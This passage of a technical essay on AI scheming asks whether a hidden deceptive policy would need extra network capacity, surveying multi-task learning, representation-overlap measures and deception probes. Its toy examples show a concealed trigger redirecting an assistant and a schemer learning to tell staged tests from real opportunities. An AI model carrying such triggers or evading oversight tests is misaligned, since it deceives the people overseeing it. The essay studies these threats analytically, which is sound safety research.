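| Swin-Tiny | 37.4% | 55.2% | 27.5° |
| Swin-Base | 40.3% | 59.6% | 25.9° |
| Swin-Large | 41.8% | 61.3% | 25.1° |

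These scores do not show whether negative transfer shrank, because the comparison lacks separate networks of each size. A larger network might have improved even more on each task alone. The conflict shares are also hard to interpret. Two unrelated gradients in random directions conflict about half the time, so a rise from 37 to 42 per cent might mean that the gradients came closer to right angles, not that they opposed each other more strongly. (Near-orthogonal gradients are also what some theories predict for rare tasks in large models.)

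The same caution applies to *Decouple before Integration* (2026), which studied language models with 7 and 8 billion weights, trained jointly with supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example answers) and reinforcement learning. The paper reports a conflict ratio close to 0.5 throughout joint training and takes this as evidence of persistent conflict. But unrelated gradients would produce the same ratio, whether it is calculated from whole gradients or from the signs of the gradients for individual weights.

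Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, measured a related quantity in a language model with 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned it separately on mathematics, science, logic and coding, then compared the total weight changes from each run. After supervised fine-tuning, the cosines between the changes for different tasks were around 0.1 or more in size, and some were negative. After reinforcement learning, they were about 0.00001. These figures compare the end results of whole training runs, so they do not measure how often individual steps conflicted.

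The supervised results also show how much the order of training matters. Learning the four tasks one after another lowered accuracy by an average of 23.1 per cent relative to the original model, and accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 31 to 9 per cent. Learning them in a mixture raised average accuracy by 7.4 per cent. The model could evidently hold all four skills, but in staged training the later steps damaged earlier skills because they included no loss on the earlier tasks.

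### Direct tests of the prediction

In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) tested whether gradient conflict predicts how well a network performs on a task. They took target tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and trained each one with different random groups of other tasks. They measured conflict by the cosine similarity between the target's gradient and the combined gradient, where lower similarity means more conflict. More conflict was correlated with worse training conditions, such as a sharper loss surface, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more. But it had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. For a task that involved distinguishing kinds of fish, the group with the lowest gradient similarity gave the best accuracy.

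This is evidence against conflict as a predictor of results on new data, but weaker evidence against an effect on the training loss, which is what premise 3 concerns. In most of the settings Mueller and colleagues examined, joint training ended with a higher training loss than separate training, even for some tasks where joint training did better on new data. They attribute the higher loss to gradient conflict, but a shortage of capacity could also raise it, and their comparison cannot distinguish the two.

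In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a small network that shared every weight between two tasks: drawing a coloured grid from a description and answering questions about such a grid. Across 63 training runs, gradient conflict early in training had a rank correlation of −0.20 with the final average score on the two tasks. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.46 to 0.08, so the data are compatible with no relation or a moderate negative one. In a separate set of runs, they also used projection to remove increasing amounts of the conflict, and the scores stayed flat.

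Training loss and the effective rank of the network's last-layer features (roughly the number of independent directions in which those features vary) were both much better predictors than gradient conflict. Jiang and colleagues ran everything on a laptop and caution that such a small test cannot refute claims about any particular large model. The test does show that removing conflict does not always improve the result, even when both tasks compete for every weight.

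### Conflict with a policy that has no training loss

Ordinary training computes no loss for a hidden policy, but someone studying a model organism could define one for its hidden behaviour and calculate the gradient. If that gradient conflicted with the gradient of the aligned-looking policy, further training on good behaviour would tend to erode the hidden policy, at least at first, much as later stages eroded earlier skills in Zhu and colleagues' model.

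Gradient conflict would bear on whether the hidden policy survives training, not on whether it raises the training loss. The policy could take up width that the aligned-looking policy needs without any conflict appearing. If training has settled into a local minimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero, and so is its inner product with any other gradient. The network would then show no conflict even if much better weights existed elsewhere. To find out whether the hidden policy raises the training loss, an experimenter would have to compare that loss with the loss of an equally well-trained network of the same size that lacks the policy.

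## Task relatedness and the skills that honest and deceptive behaviour share

Without such a comparison for a real schemer, we can still ask how much a network that already behaves well would have to add to hold a hidden policy too. It may need to add very little if the two behaviours are closely related. *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning* (2020) calls relatedness "typically difficult to define", and theorists have tried several definitions. One compares the tasks' data, another compares the features they need, and a third measures the length of the instructions that turn one task into the other.

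### One task as a transformation of another

*Exploiting Task Relatedness for Multiple Task Learning* (Ben-David and Schuller, 2003) defines two tasks as related if a transformation from a known set turns the distribution that generates one task's examples into the distribution that generates the other's. For example, if two supermarket scales photograph the same kinds of fruit but one camera is mounted at an angle, rotating the pictures turns one scale's data into the other's. Earlier theories had instead defined tasks as related if a learning algorithm gave similar results on them.

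Petangoda, Monk and Deisenroth (2020), in *A Foliated View of Transfer Learning*, explain the benefit with functions of one variable. Suppose a network has learned f(x) = sin x, and the second task is to learn f(x) + a, where a is unknown. One noise-free example is enough to find a. If the second function can also be stretched, giving bf(x) + a, two examples are enough. For 3 sin x + 2, the value at x = 0 is 2, which gives a = 2, and the value at x = π/2 is 5, which gives b = 3. Allowing more transformations makes more tasks count as related, but leaves more to learn about each one.

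Ben-David and Schuller prove that, under certain conditions, a task needs fewer examples when it is learned with related tasks than when it is learned alone. According to *Learning Multiple Tasks with Kernel Methods*, their bounds hold for every task, while earlier bounds held only for the average across tasks. The result depends on the strong assumption that the tasks are related by one of the known transformations.

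Petangoda and colleagues distinguish relatedness from similarity, which means a small distance between two tasks. Similarity is a poor way to compare a schemer with an honest assistant. The two might give identical answers on every training input, so that any distance averaged over those inputs is zero, yet answer completely differently when the schemer has a real opportunity to scheme. Guarantees that rest on similarity fail here too. In their survey of negative transfer, Zhang and colleagues quote a bound by which a model's error in a new setting is at most its error in the old one, plus half the divergence between the two settings' inputs, plus a constant. If networks of the same kind as the model can tell the settings apart perfectly, the divergence reaches its maximum and the bound no longer limits the error.

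The hidden policy can be better described as a transformation of the honest one. If an assistant chooses its actions by planning towards a goal, the hidden policy could use the same planning with a different goal. This assumes that the network keeps its goal separate enough from its planning for the goal to change while the planning stays the same.

### Tasks that need the same features

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, assumes that tasks come at random from one environment, such as the problems of recognising each of many people's faces. A shared trunk with W weights computes k features, and each task has a branch with k + 1 weights. Baxter proves that the number of examples each task needs is at most of the order of

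k + W/n

where n is the number of tasks. The tasks divide the cost of learning the trunk among them, and each pays for its own branch.

A trunk with 1,000 inputs, 500 units in its first layer and 50 features in its second has 500 × 1,001 + 50 × 501 = 525,550 weights, and each branch has 51. Dividing the trunk's weights equally among the tasks and adding one branch for each gives about 525,600 weights for a single task, 5,300 per task for a hundred tasks and 104 per task for ten thousand. The theorem multiplies these figures by further factors, so they show how the number of examples needed per task falls, not the number itself. Once the trunk is trained, a new task from the same environment needs on the order of k examples.

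The guarantee for new tasks applies to their average loss. If the best branches have an average loss of 0.01 across the environment, up to a tenth of the tasks could still have a best loss of 0.1 or more. Even if a deceptive policy came from the same environment as the training tasks, the features learned from those tasks might work badly for it.

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, separate the sources of error similarly. They bound the excess error, meaning the error beyond the best that this kind of network could achieve. One part of the bound comes from learning the shared features and shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Another comes from learning the branches and shrinks as each task gets more examples. For K linear features and inputs that vary equally in d directions, the bound with very many tasks is √(K/d) times the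 usual bound for separate learning. With 10 features and 1,000 directions, it is a tenth of the usual bound. If K is close to d, sharing barely improves the bound.

Maurer and colleagues hope that good shared features exist, but they don't assume it in their proof. Their bound holds even if the best achievable error is large.

### Counting the extra bits

The description length of a task is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes its solution, in some fixed programming language. One can measure how related task B is to task A by the length of the shortest program for B that can call a finished program for A. For the tilted camera, the extra program is "rotate the picture, then do what the first scale does". Naming one of 360 whole-degree angles takes about 9 bits, and the instruction to rotate takes a few more. *Learning to Transfer* (2021) makes the general point that identifying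 a task takes less information when one knows which set of related tasks it belongs to.

Baxter also studied how much information each task needs, rather than how many examples. *Learning Model Bias* (2019), an early paper that went online much later, reports that this approach gives a bound of exactly the form a + b/n.

A simple case shows where the form comes from. Suppose the trunk is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities and each branch is one of 2³⁰, on lists that someone fixed before seeing any data. Describing the solutions to n tasks takes 1,000 + 30n bits, or 30 + 1,000/n per task. By a standard argument, if each task has m independent examples and errors lie between 0 and 1, then with 95 per cent probability the average error on new data exceeds the training error by at most

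√( [(30 + 1,000/n) ln 2 + (ln 20)/n] / 2m )

To keep this gap below 0.1, a single task needs about 35,800 examples, while each of 50 tasks needs only about 1,740 because there are fewer bits per task.

The bit count depends on the programming language, and switching to another language can add more bits than the whole difference between two closely related tasks. A small count is therefore meaningful only relative to a set of concepts that are already available. For a hidden policy, the relevant concepts are those the network has learned for its other work.

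### The argument from shared competence

An assistant that helps with a grant application has to write well, know how funders decide, plan the document and work out what the user wants. A schemer that aims for high reward needs the same abilities, because it would score worse without them. It also needs a model of what its overseer wants so that it can appear to comply, while an honest assistant uses that model to do what the overseer wants.

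On this view, honest and deceptive behaviour differ only in a goal and in a condition for acting on it. If the network already has concepts for both, the extra description only has to point to them. Carlsmith's calculation uses a model with 10,000 concepts, and pointing to one of them takes 14 bits. Two pointers and a short rule joining them might fit into 40 bits, the size of two and a half weights at the commonly used 16 bits each. The roughly one million weights he allows for each concept are already in the network.

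The bits for the goal may matter even less to how likely a schemer is than to how much room it takes. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, a schemer with one particular goal becomes 2¹⁴, or 16,384, times less likely. But if any of the 10,000 concepts could be the goal, the possible schemers together keep 10,000/16,384 of the probability, or 61 per cent.

### A toy assistant with one switch

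Counting weights suits premise 3 better than counting bits. A hypothetical warehouse assistant reads 1,000 numbers about a parcel and its surroundings, then sends the parcel to one of eight depots. It uses the trunk described above. Each depot has 51 weights that turn the trunk's features into a score, and the parcel goes to the depot with the highest score. The whole network has 525,550 + 8 × 51 = 525,958 weights. The assistant sends each parcel to the depot on its label, except when a certain lamp is off, in which case it sends every parcel to depot 7.

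Suppose one of the 50 features is already 1 when the lamp is off and 0 when it is on, and scores otherwise lie between 0 and 10. Raising the weight between this feature and depot 7's score from 0 to 20 changes nothing when the lamp is on, but when it is off, depot 7 scores at least 20 and always has the highest score. The change adds no weights to the network and takes about 25 bits to describe: 3 for the depot, 6 for the feature and 16 for the new value.

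If the lamp is always on during training, computing such a feature does nothing to lower the loss, so training doesn't favour it. If the honest job needs the feature, perhaps because fragile parcels must wait when the lamp is off, training includes parcels with the lamp off, and sending them to depot 7 raises the loss. A hidden policy could avoid both problems by using a new combination of familiar signals, such as the lamp being off while the loading door is open, if the two never occur together in training. This requires one more feature in the trunk, with 501 weights, and one more weight for each depot to read it.

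| What the network already has | Weights added | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| A feature for the condition | 0 | 0% |
| First-layer units for the lamp and the door, but no feature that combines them | 509 | 0.1% |
| No unit or feature for the lamp, when the lamp alone is the condition | 1,561 | 0.3% |
| Nothing that the second behaviour can use | 525,958 | 100% |

Most of the added weights in the middle rows can be zero. If a single input number encodes whether the lamp is on, five non-zero weights are enough for the third row. A network that cannot grow would instead have to drop one of its 50 features, which would raise the training loss if that feature was useful.

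Sending everything to depot 7 takes no skill, but a similar switch could redirect an assistant that plans. Suppose its planner receives a goal as a list of 50 numbers, g. With a feature c that is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the network can pass on

g + c(g′ − g)

which is g in ordinary use and g′ when the condition holds. This takes 50 further weights, however elaborate the planner is, and all of the planner's skill then serves the second goal.

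If the condition never holds in training, weight decay can undo such a switch. A decay of one part in 100,000 per step would halve the weight of 20 in about 69,000 steps, after which depot 7 would no longer be certain to win.

### Skills that honest work might not need

The lamp is easy to recognise, but developers can stage opportunities to misbehave and see what a model does. Suppose one training parcel in a thousand arrives with the lamp off, the door open and a concealed camera recording. If the labels spread parcels evenly over the depots, the toy assistant misroutes seven-eighths of these, or about 0.09 per cent of all training parcels, and gradient steps act to weaken the switch. For the hidden policy to survive training, the network must also learn a feature that separates staged opportunities from real ones. A schemer might also have to keep its lies consistent over months and remember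 what each person knows.

Honest work needs weaker versions of the skills used in deception. An assistant has to consider who will read a report and avoid contradicting what it wrote earlier. A language model also learns from novels and court records, and it predicts them better if it can follow a liar's reasoning. Training therefore already develops some understanding of deception and oversight.

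This reply applies only to skill that lowers the training loss. Spotting staged opportunities much better than any training task requires would take features that don't lower it. A schemer could do without those features by acting only on unmistakable opportunities. That condition would take less capacity to represent, but it would leave the schemer fewer chances to act. The capacity the hidden policy needs therefore depends partly on how well it has to perform.

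A schemer could also store only its goal and work out the rest when an opportunity arises. That saves weights but not computation, and a short program can take a lot of computation to run. For example, given a program that multiplies two numbers, one line is enough to describe a program that finds a number's factors by trying every pair until the product matches, but running it takes far longer than one multiplication. "Pursue this goal without getting caught" may be an equally short addition to a helpful assistant, and take just as much work to carry out. A model that writes out its reasoning can reuse the same weights at every step, so it may not need a larger network for this. Most of the computation would also happen outside training, when the schemer acts, but the schemer has to check for opportunities during training as well.

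### Bounds on data and bounds on capacity

The theorems on relatedness mostly concern how much data a learner needs, while premise 3 concerns capacity. Baxter considers only the number of examples. His bound has the form

loss on new data ≤ training loss + ε

and enough examples make ε small. The training loss, which is what premise 3 is about, can be anything. By his upper bound, adding tasks never increases the number of examples each one needs. This is compatible with the negative transfer that Kang and others measured, because a trunk that is too narrow can raise the training loss while ε stays small. Later theory has kept the same target. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) still defines the aim of learning as a low risk on future data.

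Besides, a theorem that 2,000 examples would be enough to learn a hidden policy has no bearing on a model that gets none.

One can reply that Baxter's proof also accounts for how much the network has to represent. The number of examples needed depends on how many different functions the network can represent, and his bound on the logarithm of that number is proportional to (k + 1)n + W. Each further task adds only k + 1 to this, because it uses the trunk's existing features. So if those features suffice for a second behaviour, it needs few extra weights as well as few extra examples. But the theorem doesn't show that they suffice, and the argument from shared competence has to establish that they do.

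A new task can take few extra bits to describe and still need extra width in the shared layer. In the linear model of Wu and colleagues, suppose that this layer holds the solutions to ten tasks at right angles to one another, and that none of them uses the 11th of 1,000 measurements. A new task whose answer is the 11th measurement takes only 10 bits to describe, because 10 bits are enough to pick out one measurement in 1,000, but it needs one more unit of width. A new task that mixes the ten existing solutions in arbitrary proportions needs no extra width, even though listing the ten proportions at 16 bits each takes 160 bits.

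## Measuring how far two tasks overlap inside a network

If the argument from shared competence is right, a hidden policy would mostly use features the network already has for its honest work. Researchers can check how much two tasks share inside a trained network by comparing their activations (the numbers a layer's units output for a given input), comparing the units or weights each task depends on, or measuring how training on one task changes the other's loss.

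High overlap can be good or bad, since sharing features saves width but also lets a gradient step on one task upset the other.

### Similarity of activations

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compare layers by linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). The same n inputs go through two networks, and the matrices X and Y record the activations, with one row per input and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's mean,

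CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if both layers treat the same inputs as similar to one another, and 0 if no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other. If one network learns to name fruit, another learns to judge ripeness, and their CKA on the same pictures is high, a shared trunk probably needs little extra width. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on different sets of images had similar early layers but different later ones.

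CKA doesn't change if the activations are rotated or the units are reordered. The CKA between a layer before and after training on a second task can therefore be 1, even though the first task's branch no longer works because the information has moved to other units.

CKA also gives little weight to small features. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) explains that CKA weights the main directions of variation by how much of the variance they account for. Suppose two layers share a feature with a standard deviation of 3, and each also has an unrelated feature with a standard deviation of 1. Their CKA is 3⁴/(3⁴ + 1), or about 0.99. The condition for acting on a hidden goal could be one of these small features.

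With too few inputs, CKA is high even for unrelated layers. For two layers of p units with random activations on n inputs, it is about p/(n + p), which is 0.8 for 4,000 units and 1,000 inputs. Conversely, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function and still have a CKA close to zero, because they scale or duplicate their features differently.

### Overlap of subspaces

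One can also compare the directions that two tasks use within a single layer. A direction is a fixed pattern of activity across the layer's d units. Let the columns of U be the k directions in which activations vary most on task A, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and let V hold the same for task B. Then

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

The overlap is 1 if both tasks use the same k-dimensional subspace and 0 if their subspaces are at right angles. If two tasks each use 10 directions, with three in common and the rest at right angles, the overlap is 0.3 and the tasks together occupy 17 directions. *Keep It CALM* (2026), a paper on image generators, notes that two random subspaces have an expected overlap of k/d, where d is the number of units in the layer. For 10 directions in a layer of 1,000 units, that is 0.01.

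Subspace overlap is directly linked to interference. In a linear layer, a gradient step on an input x changes the output for another input x′ in proportion to x · x′. If the two tasks' activations are orthogonal, training the next layer on one task leaves its output on the other unchanged. If the activations overlap, training on one task can help or harm the other, depending on what outputs the two tasks need.

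The overlap between two tasks can easily exceed the chance level k/d, because real activations don't spread evenly over all directions. If a layer of 1,000 units uses only 100 directions, two unrelated tasks with 10 directions each have an expected overlap of 0.1, ten times k/d. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured the directions that separate a language model's personas in medicine, code, finance and sports. The overlap between domains averaged 0.513, about 657 times chance. But the overlap was 0.801 for style directions and 0.455 for topic directions. An overlap hundreds of times above chance may therefore be ordinary for that model, and other contrasts in the same model are a better baseline than k/d.

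A hidden policy might use far fewer directions than honest work does. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) divides the overlap between two subspaces by the dimension of the smaller one, so a score of 1 means that the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger. We would expect this given the argument from shared competence. But if honest work uses 500 of 1,000 directions, even a random direction has an expected score of 0.5.

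### Shared units, connections and weights

A circuit is a set of units or connections that is enough to perform a task. To find one, researchers often use pairs of similar inputs with different answers, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". For each unit, they estimate how much the network's preference for "are" would fall if the unit had its activation from the other sentence. The units with the largest effects form the circuit. The usual measure of overlap between circuits A and B is intersection over union:

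IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 100 units that share 20 have an intersection over union (IoU) of 20/180, or 0.11. If each circuit is a fraction q of all units, picked at random, the expected IoU is about q/(2 − q), which is 0.0005 when q is 0.1 per cent.

If a circuit of 10 units shares all its units with a circuit of 1,000, their IoU is only 0.01. *The Validation Gap* (2025) therefore also divides the intersection by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives 1 in this case.

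Both ratios count all shared units equally, though a few may do most of the work. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, add a test of function. They run task A while leaving only B's circuit intact and giving every other connection its activation from the paired input with a different answer. The test, which they call cross-task faithfulness, gives

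F = (m_B − m_pair) / (m_full − m_pair)

where m is the network's preference for the right answer: m_B with B's circuit alone, m_full in the intact network, and m_pair on the paired input. If F is close to 1, B's circuit is enough to do A.

Tasks can also use the same weights without interfering. If task A's loss depends only on w₁ + w₂ and task B's only on w₁ − w₂, both tasks need both weights, so their masks (the lists of weights each needs) have an IoU of 1, but their gradients are always at right angles. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for such directions in weight space, each affecting the output on only some inputs. They expect circuits in real networks to share weights, since keeping all circuits at right angles would limit how many could fit.

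### The effect of a step on another task's loss

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Harnessing Transference in Multi-Task Learning*, measure how much a gradient step on task i changes the loss on task j. They move the shared weights one step along task i's gradient, compute task j's loss again on the same examples, and report

Z = 1 − (loss on j after the step) / (loss on j before it)

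A positive value means the step helped task j, and a negative value means the step harmed it. In the experiments, a step on one task often raised the other tasks' losses, by amounts that depended heavily on the tasks.

In the network with one weight w and losses (w − 3)² and (w − 1)², the sign of Z depends on when it is measured, although the tasks are equally incompatible throughout. At w = 0, a step on the first task with step size 0.1 moves w to 0.6 and lowers the second task's loss from 1 to 0.16, so Z is 0.84. At w = 2, the best compromise, a step on the first task with the same step size raises the second task's loss from 1 to 1.44, so Z is −0.44.

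For small steps, Z is about η times the inner product of the two gradients, divided by task j's loss. It therefore shares gradient conflict's weakness as a guide to lasting harm. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) renames the measure "inter-task affinity", averages it over training, and uses the result to decide which tasks to train together.

Affinities between pairs of tasks can also miss the combined effect of several tasks on a target. In their study of surrogate models, Li and colleagues trained networks on random groups of source tasks, then fitted a score for each source so that the sum of a group's scores predicts the target's loss. In predicting whether a group would help or harm the target, this method scored about four times as high as earlier approximations on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. It works better partly because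 it uses the results of complete training runs, which take much more compute than single training steps.

### Forgetting at intermediate similarity

Similar tasks can harm each other more or less than dissimilar ones. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained small image networks on one task and then another, and measured how much accuracy the networks lost on the first. A network trained to distinguish two kinds of object lost less accuracy when the second task also involved objects than when it involved animals. But when the first task included two animals and two objects, and the second involved only objects, the network lost more accuracy on the original objects than on the animals.

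Ramasesh and colleagues explain the difference by what the first task made the network represent. A network that has seen only objects has no reason to give animals features of their own, so even the animal task uses the features for objects. A network that has learned both has more separate features for each. They analyse a simplified network whose features g stay fixed after the first task, while its last layer keeps learning. A step on the second task changes the output for a first-task input x by

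Δf(x) = −η Σ g(x) · g(x′) ∂L/∂f(x′)

where the sum runs over the second task's inputs x′. If the features for the two tasks are at right angles, nothing changes and the network forgets nothing. If the tasks are identical, the second one is just more practice. Forgetting requires features that overlap and outputs that need to change. As a crude illustration, let the overlap be s and the needed change 1 − s. Their product, s(1 − s), is largest at s = 0.5.

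To test this, they mixed images and labels from the first task into those of a dissimilar second task in varying proportions, and forgetting was indeed worst for intermediate mixtures. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a theoretical study in 2021 also found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. These results are for tasks learned one after another, not together. They suggest that later training on good behaviour would damage a hidden policy most if the two shared some features but needed different outputs from them.

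### Shared and separate circuits in language models

Large language models use partly separate neurons for different skills. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task they found the 0.1 per cent of neurons that mattered most. These sets overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average for two tasks in the same domain and by 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Replacing the activations of one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9 per cent on other tasks in its domain, but by only 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains. The 3.0 per cent overlap is about 60 times that of random sets of the same size, so the domains are not completely separate.

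Kisako and colleagues found a similar separation between arithmetic and language in five models with up to about 8 billion weights. The models used similar circuits for arithmetic whether the problem was written in numerals or words, but they used different circuits to calculate 2 * 1 + 3 and to spell it out in words. The researchers caution that low overlap does not prove independence, because a few shared connections can matter a great deal.

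Not all studies find such clear boundaries. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) reports a median IoU of 0.11 between the connections that different tasks use. Tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, overlapped no more with one another than with other kinds of task.

How far two tasks appear to overlap depends on the size of the components compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks in five models, first using large components such as whole layers of neurons. At that scale, disabling a task's own circuit reduced performance on it by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. With individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. But few neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next, so a low overlap between two tasks may partly reflect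 how much circuits vary within each task. Measured overlap also depends on the method used to find the circuits. Two methods' circuits for the same task had an intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.23 at the level of large components, while one method's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

### Honest and deceptive answers in one model

Suppose a language model can correctly answer 1,000 factual questions. An experimenter instructs it to answer half of them truthfully and to lie on the other half. Using different questions for each condition prevents shared names from creating overlap. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) takes the same precaution when comparing lying with sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion). The experimenter records a layer's activations just before each answer, then finds the ten main directions for each condition and computes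 the overlap between the two sets.

The overlap between truthful answers and lies needs to be compared with other overlaps from the same model. Comparing two random halves of the truthful questions shows how high the overlap can be when the behaviour is the same, and comparing with an unrelated task, such as translation, shows how high it is when the behaviours have little in common. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes a split-half comparison of this kind for circuits. Circuits would also make it possible to test whether the circuit for truthful answers is enough to produce most of the lies. If it were, lying would need few connections of its own.

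The main difficulty is that the prompts differ as well as the behaviour. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that instructions to deceive shift a model's internal features, mostly in its early and middle layers. The shift may reflect preparation to lie or just the presence of an instruction about lying.

Work on probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, shows how serious this confound is. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a careful design that puts the same true statement after an honest or a dishonest instruction and leaves out the last five tokens. The text of the answer is then the same in both conditions, but the instruction still differs. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that the labels in such designs record which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. If it lies at rate h under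 the honest instruction and rate d under the deceptive one, the label matches its behaviour in a fraction

½[(1 − h) + d]

of trials. With h = 0.05 and d = 0.6, that is 77.5 per cent. If the model always obeys, the label matches every time, and the data cannot show whether the probe detects the instruction or the lie. In the paper's own experiments, such probes did not consistently give higher scores to actual lies. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that its probes detected the deceptive prompt, not whether the model had succeeded in deceiving.

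To separate a deceptive policy from the wording of the prompts, the experimenter can vary the wording independently of the behaviour. Some prompts could mention lying but ask for the truth, while others could give the model a reason to mislead without using any word for deception. Directions that follow the behaviour across all these wordings are better candidates for a deceptive policy than directions that follow the word "lie". Using identical prompts would not solve the problem, because a network with fixed weights has the same activations for the same prompt. The activations for a sampled lie and a sampled truth would differ only once the answers themselves differed.

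An experiment with instructed lies would also leave out the features that a schemer needs to recognise a real opportunity, because the instruction already tells the model what to do.

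## How interference changes with model size

A larger network has more room for the features that two tasks do not share, so harm from a shortage of capacity should shrink as networks grow. In 2022, Shaham and colleagues tested this on translation. They trained networks of four different widths but the same number of layers, with 11 million, 44 million, 176 million and about 705 million weights. Each network learned to translate English into Spanish and other languages, and the researchers compared its loss on Spanish with that of a network of the same size that learned only Spanish.

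In one mixture, 15.2 million English–Spanish sentence pairs made up 20 per cent of the training data. Training on the other languages as well made translation into Spanish much worse in networks with 11 and 44 million weights. It did not harm translation at 176 million weights, and it improved translation at 705 million. All of these networks are tiny by today's standards, but the study is useful because it varied several possible causes of harm separately.

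### The other factors in translation

The Spanish share of the data strongly affected the results. Shaham and colleagues kept all 15.2 million Spanish pairs and varied the combined amount of French, Czech, Russian and Chinese data from an eighth to eight times the amount of Spanish, so the Spanish share ranged from 89 to 11 per cent. More data in the other languages harmed Spanish performance more in the two smaller networks, but larger networks could benefit from it. In a run with only 3.8 million Spanish pairs, about 3 per cent of the mixture, the largest network's loss on Spanish was over 10 per cent lower than that of its Spanish-only counterpart.

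Interference depended on model size relative to the amount of Spanish data. The network with 176 million weights, trained on 15.2 million Spanish pairs, gave almost the same curve as the one with 44 million weights, trained on 3.8 million. Both had about 12 weights per Spanish pair, and the gain turned into harm at the same mixture.

The number of languages made little difference. When the experimenters spread a fixed amount of non-Spanish data over one, four or fourteen languages, more languages helped Spanish slightly if Spanish data were scarce, but this effect faded with more Spanish data or a larger network. Language similarity also mattered little. With 118,000 Spanish pairs, French helped Spanish more than Chinese did if the network was large enough, but with all 15.2 million pairs, the choice of language hardly mattered.

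Later studies found that language similarity matters more. Longpre and colleagues compared pairs of languages and found that sharing a script and sharing a language family were each associated with significantly better transfer. *Interference Matrix* (2025), which studied 83 languages in models that encode text without generating it, found that harm was more closely related to script than to language family. Languages with little data were the most vulnerable and were also more likely to harm others. These results may be compatible with the translation study, because Longpre and colleagues measured how long a model takes to reach a given loss, while Shaham and colleagues compared the best losses their networks reached. A related language could speed up learning without improving the final result.

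Part of the gain at 705 million weights may have come from reduced overfitting, since the Spanish-only network would have trained on each Spanish pair dozens of times in a full run. Overfitting is less likely at 11 million weights, where a network has fewer weights than there are sentence pairs. The harm at that size looks like the result of too little capacity, but the gain at 705 million weights doesn't prove that the languages had stopped competing for capacity.

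### Which features a narrow network keeps

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) explain why a task's share of the data should matter so much. They analyse a linear network with a shared layer of width N, like that of Wu and colleagues, except that a task can have several numbers to predict instead of one. Task k makes up a fraction πₖ of the examples. Its correct answers depend on several features of the input, and λₖⱼ is the amount by which feature j reduces the task's loss. All the features are at right angles to one another, so no task can use another task's features.

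Keeping a feature lowers the average training loss by how often its task occurs times how much the feature helps with that task. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility:

uₖⱼ = πₖ λₖⱼ

The best shared layer of width N provably keeps the N features with the highest utility. The remaining average loss is the sum of the utilities of the features it leaves out.

Suppose a common task makes up 90 per cent of the examples and a rare one 10 per cent, and each has five features worth 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Weighted by task frequency, the common task's features have utilities of 0.9, 0.45, 0.225, 0.1125 and about 0.056. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.1, so it ranks fifth overall.

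| Width | Common task: variation missed | Rare task: variation missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 100% |
| 4 | 3% | 100% |
| 5 | 3% | 48% |
| 6 | 0% | 48% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

At width 4, the shared network learns nothing about the rare task, although a network of the same width trained on that task alone would miss only 3 per cent of the variation. Sharing does not reduce performance on the common task at this width. The negative transfer to the rare task comes from a shortage of width and ends once the network is wide enough.

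A feature that only a hidden policy uses does not lower the training loss, so a network at its optimum would drop it before any feature that does.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule by training networks on 32 tasks with different frequencies. In the simplest test, each task had a single feature, and a network of width N learned almost exactly the N most frequent tasks. In the main experiment, where tasks had several features, each task's loss also matched the rule. Training ten times longer did not lower the loss, so the narrow networks had not stopped too early.

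The order of learning depends on more than task frequency. When the experimenters gave rarer tasks more features that mattered, some of those features had higher utility than the weaker features of common tasks, and networks learned them first. A network can therefore start learning a rare task before it has finished learning a common one.

### Two perpendicular tasks at width 1

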